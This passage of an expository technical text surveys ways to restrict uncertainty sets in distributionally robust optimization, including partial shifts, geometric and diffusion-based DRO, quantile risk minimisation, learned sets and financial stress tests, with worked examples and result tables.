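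The guarantee also no longer holds if labels depend on a variable missing from the data, such as English proficiency in the move from California to Puerto Rico. Duchi and colleagues offer a version with an extra parameter, $\delta$, that limits how much a hidden variable can change the expected loss at any input. With a large $\delta$, this version reverts to ordinary DRO, so a modeller who can't rule out strong hidden causes gains little from the restriction.

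Other knowledge concerns a single step in how the data arise. Two hospitals may admit similar patients but differ in how often their doctors order a blood test. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* divides the variables into those that stay fixed ($z$), those that may change ($w$) and the rest ($v$), and replaces one factor of the distribution:

$$P(z)\,P(w\mid z)\,P(v\mid w,z)\;\;\to\;\;P(z)\,Q(w\mid z)\,P(v\mid w,z).$$

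The adversary selects the fraction of patients with the highest expected loss, but it cannot change the proportion of each kind of patient. The method only evaluates models that have already been trained.

The researchers applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let doctors' decisions about ordering a test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case subgroup with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, and the model's estimated accuracy on that subgroup was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

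Here a real shift did come close to the worst case, perhaps because the uncertainty set was narrow. In the random model of Jin and colleagues, effects cancel out because a shift has many independent parts, but a shift in one habit of doctors has few. This evidence comes from only one pair of hospitals, and the loss of accuracy was small.

A narrow uncertainty set can still contain shifts that seem implausible. In the smallest worst-case subgroups, the link between having sepsis and getting the test became weak, as if doctors tested almost at random. With parametric robustness sets, the modeller can also restrict the form of the shift. Suppose doctors test 10% of healthy patients and 60% of sick ones, and the modeller allows only one change in the log-odds of a test, the same for everyone. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes the two rates to 23% and 80%. The adversary can no longer raise one rate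 while lowering the other, as in the earlier example from the same work, where doctors tested the healthy more and the sick less. But if a new hospital did have such a policy, perhaps because it screens healthy patients before surgery, the evaluation would not cover it.

No method of this kind can assess situations that the data don't contain. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* gives the example of judging performance in an intensive care unit from emergency department records.

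### Following the shape of the data

Often nobody can say which variables will change, but the records themselves suggest which inputs occur together. In 2022 Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, used this to restrict how the adversary moves weight. They link each record to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and weight can travel only along the links. Leaving out a small term that evens out the weights, the share $p_i$ of record $i$ changes at the rate

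$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i - \ell_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the current share of whichever record is losing weight. Weight flows towards higher losses, and it flows faster when the difference in loss is larger. The modeller sets the number of steps instead of a radius.

If the original five storms are each linked to the next heavier one with strength 1, a step of 0.1 moves 0.1 × 0.2 × 3.6, or 7.2 points, of weight from the 40 mm storm to the 60 mm storm, and 0.2 points from the 30 mm storm to the 40 mm storm. The 60 mm storm then has 27.2% of the weight, the 40 mm storm 13.0% and the others about 20% each. Weight from the 10 mm storm can reach the 60 mm storm only through the storms in between. A single mislabelled record can therefore quickly take the weight of its few neighbours, but not that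 of the whole data set.

To test this, Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with a misleading input that rose with the outcome in 95% of them and fell with it in the other 5%. In the new test groups, the input fell with the outcome even more strongly. The table gives the root-mean-square error, including for one of these groups after the researchers corrupted 20 training labels.

| | Majority of the training data | New group | New group, 20 corrupted labels |
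|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.411 | 0.757 | 0.855 |
| KL DRO | 0.370 | 0.728 | 0.868 |
| Geometric DRO | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.553 |
| Geometric DRO, 100 neighbours | 0.379 | 0.688 | – |

Twenty bad labels in 10,000 removed most of the ordinary DRO methods' advantage over ERM, while geometric DRO kept nearly all of its advantage. To do so, it had to give up accuracy on the majority. On Colored MNIST, with the link between colour and label reversed at test time, geometric DRO reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 11.6% for ERM and 28.7% to 42.0% for the other DRO methods. A model that ignored colour and read every digit correctly would have scored about 80%, because a fifth of the labels were random errors.

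The graph in the last row of the table is a bad one because, with 100 neighbours per record, it links the majority to the minority, and the adversary can no longer treat the minority as a separate region. Liu and colleagues prove that their method becomes KL DRO when every record is linked to every other and there is no limit on distance. The simulated test groups also had the same overall shape as the training data, as the method assumes. Like other reweighting methods, this one cannot add storms that are missing from the training data.

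A generative model can supply new records that resemble the old ones. In 2021 Michel and co-authors used a neural text generator as the adversary for text classifiers. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, a network that produces data by removing noise step by step. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}[\ell(\theta;x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi) \le \epsilon,$$

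where $P_\phi$ is the distribution that a diffusion model with parameters $\phi$ produces, and $J$ is its ordinary training loss on the original data. The adversary retrains the generator to produce harder examples, but the generator must still fit the original data well.

Wen and Yang point out that a low $J$ limits the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual ball. A distribution in the reversed ball can't drop old records but can add new ones. On its own, this limit does little to exclude absurd examples. If 90% of a distribution is the training data and 10% is anything else, the reversed divergence is at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, whether the new storms bring 70 mm or 7,000 mm. The reversed ball is the Burg entropy ball, whose worst case in the newsvendor test had a spike at the highest possible demand. The new examples stay realistic because it is difficult to make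 a diffusion network produce such a spike while it still fits the data.

Wen and Yang tested the method on predicting renewable energy in regions and years with different distributions from the training data. Its average squared error was 0.0163, against 0.0288 for KL DRO, 0.0342 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.0450 for ordinary training. On the hardest test set, its error was 0.0509, against 0.0946 for ordinary training. These gains are large, but they come from one task. If the generator models the data incorrectly, the adversary's distributions will reflect the same errors, and it is much harder to inspect what counts as a plausible storm in a neural network than to inspect a radius in millimetres.

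Another approach is to limit how concentrated the future data can be. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, take the worst case over all distributions whose entropy, a measure of spread, is within $\gamma$ of the maximum. This rules out a distribution consisting of a single adversarial example. The modeller needs to know only the range of possible inputs. Loukas and colleagues prove that training on data spread evenly over that range is best for the 0-or-1 loss, assuming that training can reach the same error rate on any distribution. When the data are uneven, they suggest giving more weight to records from sparse regions, up to a cap.

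A distribution's entropy falls short of the maximum by its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so this set is a KL ball centred on the uniform distribution instead of the training data. Its worst case can still be severe. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of uniformly distributed inputs, and the target can be any distribution with at least the entropy of a uniform distribution over half the range. The worst-case error is then about 45%. If the real target resembles the training data, training on uniformly distributed inputs devotes effort to regions that hardly matter.

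### From the worst environment to a quantile

None of these sets contains any probabilities. With data from several environments, such as ten past floods, a modeller can estimate how often a model will do badly. Eastwood and co-authors proposed quantile risk minimisation in 2022, which chooses the model with the lowest quantile of loss across environments. For the 90% quantile, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e}\big[L_e(\theta)\le t\big] \ge 0.9,$$

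where $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$. The probability refers to a meta-distribution, a distribution from which nature draws whole environments, and the method assumes that past and future environments come from the same one.

Here are the error rates of three invented models on ten floods, from lowest to highest:

| | Error rates on ten floods (%) | Mean | 90% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
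| Model D | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 20, 30, 36 | 13.0% | 30% | 36% |
| Model E | 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 60 | 18.4% | 16% | 60% |
| Model F | 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 25, 26, 26, 27, 28 | 25.0% | 27% | 28% |

Model D has the lowest mean error, E the lowest 90% quantile and F the lowest maximum. Protecting against the worst case makes F less accurate on nearly every flood. Model E does well on nine floods and badly on the tenth, and its 90% quantile would be the same if its error on the tenth were 100%. E is a sensible choice if that flood was a dam failure and nothing like it is likely to happen again, but not if a 60% error would kill people.

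Ten environments are also too few to estimate a 90% quantile reliably. If the next flood comes from the same population as the ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the hardest for a model chosen in advance. The model's loss on the new flood then has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of exceeding the ninth-lowest of the ten losses, and a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of exceeding the highest. So the highest of the ten losses already gives roughly a 90% guarantee. Picking the model that looks best on the same ten floods weakens that guarantee. The quantile differs clearly from the worst case only with many more environments.

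Probabilities can also replace the worst case for changes to a single input. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes how probabilistically robust learning, proposed by Robey and co-authors, uses a quantile of the loss instead of its maximum, which gives a range of methods between ERM and adversarial training. Suppose a model misreads a storm record after 3 of 1,000 random measurement errors. Adversarial training treats the record as a failure, while a 99% quantile treats it as a success. The modeller has to know how measurement errors are distributed, and the quantile does not protect against a fraudster who alters the records, because the fraudster would choose those three errors.

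### Learning the set from earlier distributions

A meta-distribution can also determine the uncertainty set itself. In April 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, considered a shop that must order a new product for which it has sales data only on similar products. They turn each product's sales distribution into a point $\mu_i$ in a space where similar distributions lie close together, then fit a ball around the $M$ points:

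$$\min_{R,\,c,\,s}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{M\nu}\sum_{i=1}^M s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mu_i - c\|^2 \le R^2 + s_i,\;\; s_i \ge 0.$$

The ball has centre $c$ and radius $R$. The slack $s_i$ lets a known distribution lie outside the ball, with a penalty. At most a fraction $\nu$ of the known distributions lie outside, so with $\nu = 0.2$ the ball contains at least 80% of them. The shop then chooses the order with the lowest worst-case cost over all distributions in the ball. In contrast, Group DRO's set includes every source distribution, even unusual ones.

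If the new product is a random draw from the same meta-distribution, it will lie in the ball with probability at least $1-\nu$ as the number of sources grows, even if the amount of data per source stays limited. Most uncertainty sets have no such coverage guarantee. With few sources, however, the guarantee is weak. At 95% confidence with $M$ sources, the bound on the chance that the product falls outside the ball includes the term $\sqrt{\log(20)/2M}$. This term is 27 percentage points for 20 sources and 61 for four, before adding $\nu$ and another term.

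In simulations designed to satisfy the assumption, Li and colleagues measured the average cost of orders for two products on 100 new distributions, counting profits as negative costs.

| Sources and records per source | ERM on pooled data | All mixtures of sources | Learned ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources, 30–100 records | 42.4 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| 2 sources, 200–500 records | 39.9 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
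| 20 sources, 30–100 records | 19.7 | −4.9 | −18.4 |
| 20 sources, 200–500 records | 8.3 | −18.0 | −20.7 |

Li and colleagues also used sales of five coffees from a chain in New York, treating each in turn as the new product. The learned ball had the lowest cost for four of the five, but it beat the set of all mixtures by at most 0.8, on costs of 84 to 90. They chose the settings that gave the best overall performance, apparently on these same products. This gives methods with a tunable setting an advantage over the set of all mixtures, which has none.

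A test on investment funds shows where the assumption matters. The researchers had nine sets of funds covering the same three industries, and chose a portfolio for each set using data from the other eight. The learned ball gave the best ratio of return to risk in seven cases. The two exceptions were the only set made up of small companies and the only one that picks shares by a special strategy. On the small companies, the learned ball came fourth of five methods, with a ratio of 0.060, slightly below the 0.063 of pooled data. The set of all mixtures came first in both exceptions, with 0.100 on the small companies, and last in the other seven. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the worry that a ball around typical distributions doesn't protect against an unusual target, which needs the wider set.

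Climate change poses the same problem for floods. If storms are getting heavier, the next flood does not come from the same distribution as the last ten, so the probabilities stated for the quantile and the ball no longer hold.

### Severe but plausible scenarios in finance

Banks and their supervisors have long faced this problem in stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis. They look for scenarios that are severe but plausible. If they choose scenarios by hand, they may pick one that is too far-fetched to act on, or miss a likelier one that would cause larger losses.

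One remedy is to search for the worst scenario within a limit on plausibility. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how quantities usually move together. Suppose rises in unemployment and falls in house prices have a correlation of 0.8, with both measured in standard deviations. For changes $a$ and $b$, the squared distance from normal conditions is

$$\frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{1 - 0.8^2}.$$

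The distance is 2.1 if unemployment rises by two standard deviations and house prices fall by two, but 6.3 if both rise by two. A limit of 3 therefore admits only the first scenario. A ball that ignored the correlation would include both or neither, because the individual changes are equally large.

In 2013, Breuer and Csiszár extended this approach from single scenarios to whole distributions, treating a distribution as plausible if its KL divergence from a reference distribution is within a set limit. The worst case is then an exponential tilting of the reference distribution, as in KL DRO. The main difference from machine learning is that the reference can be a fitted model of the economy instead of a list of past records, so the plausible distributions can include crises worse than any in the data.

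The result then depends on the fitted model's tail. If the probability of a large loss falls only as a power of its size, every KL ball around the model contains distributions with an arbitrarily high expected loss. A ball around past records has the opposite fault, because its worst case can never exceed the largest recorded loss. An analyst who estimates correlations from calm years may also exclude as implausible the combination of events that brings on the next crisis.

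### Choosing how strict the limit should be

Each of these methods requires choosing a setting, such as a radius, a number of neighbours or a quantile. Validation data that contain a shift can help with this choice, and they also supply extra information. Hanselle and colleagues trained a network on ordinary small photographs, tested it on ones altered by noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and varied only the data used to choose the settings.

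| Validation data | ERM | Worst-case changes to inputs | Best combination of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 25.1% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
| Other kinds of alteration | 25.1% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| The same kind of alteration | 25.1% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

The figures are error rates. The robust methods improved as the validation data became more like the target. When settings were chosen using unaltered photographs, the combination did worse than worst-case training alone because it had more settings to get wrong. KL reweighting, the least specific restriction in the comparison, hardly helped. Its error was 26.0% with unaltered validation data.

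The best method also depended on the shift. Hanselle and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers people find more helpful, then tested it on which answers people judge less harmful. ERM was barely better than guessing, with an error of 49.0%. Worst-case changes to the inputs reduced the error to 40.1%, and random noise reduced it to 38.8%, whereas for photographs worst-case changes had been more useful than random ones.

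### Plausible and influential distributions

Limiting the set to plausible shifts doesn't address Qiao and Peng's other criticism, that training favours the wrong groups. If another dam failure is possible, dam failures belong in the set, and training will focus on them when the model predicts them badly, even if this doesn't improve its predictions about hurricanes.

A plausibility limit restricts the distributions on which the model may be used, whereas influence measures which training data would improve its performance on them, and the two can favour different data. In the DoGE experiments, French and Spanish text helped a language model predict Catalan, but a developer with only Catalan readers has no reason to prepare for French ones. Conversely, a group may be a likely target but have so few records, or such noisy ones, that giving them extra weight does little good.

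TRO combines the two ideas in one set of weights. Because its penalty keeps the adversary near the starting weights, it treats a group with a high starting weight as both a likely target and useful training data, though the group may be only one of these. GRAPE weights target tasks and training domains separately, but it needs samples from the targets, and none exist yet for the new flood.
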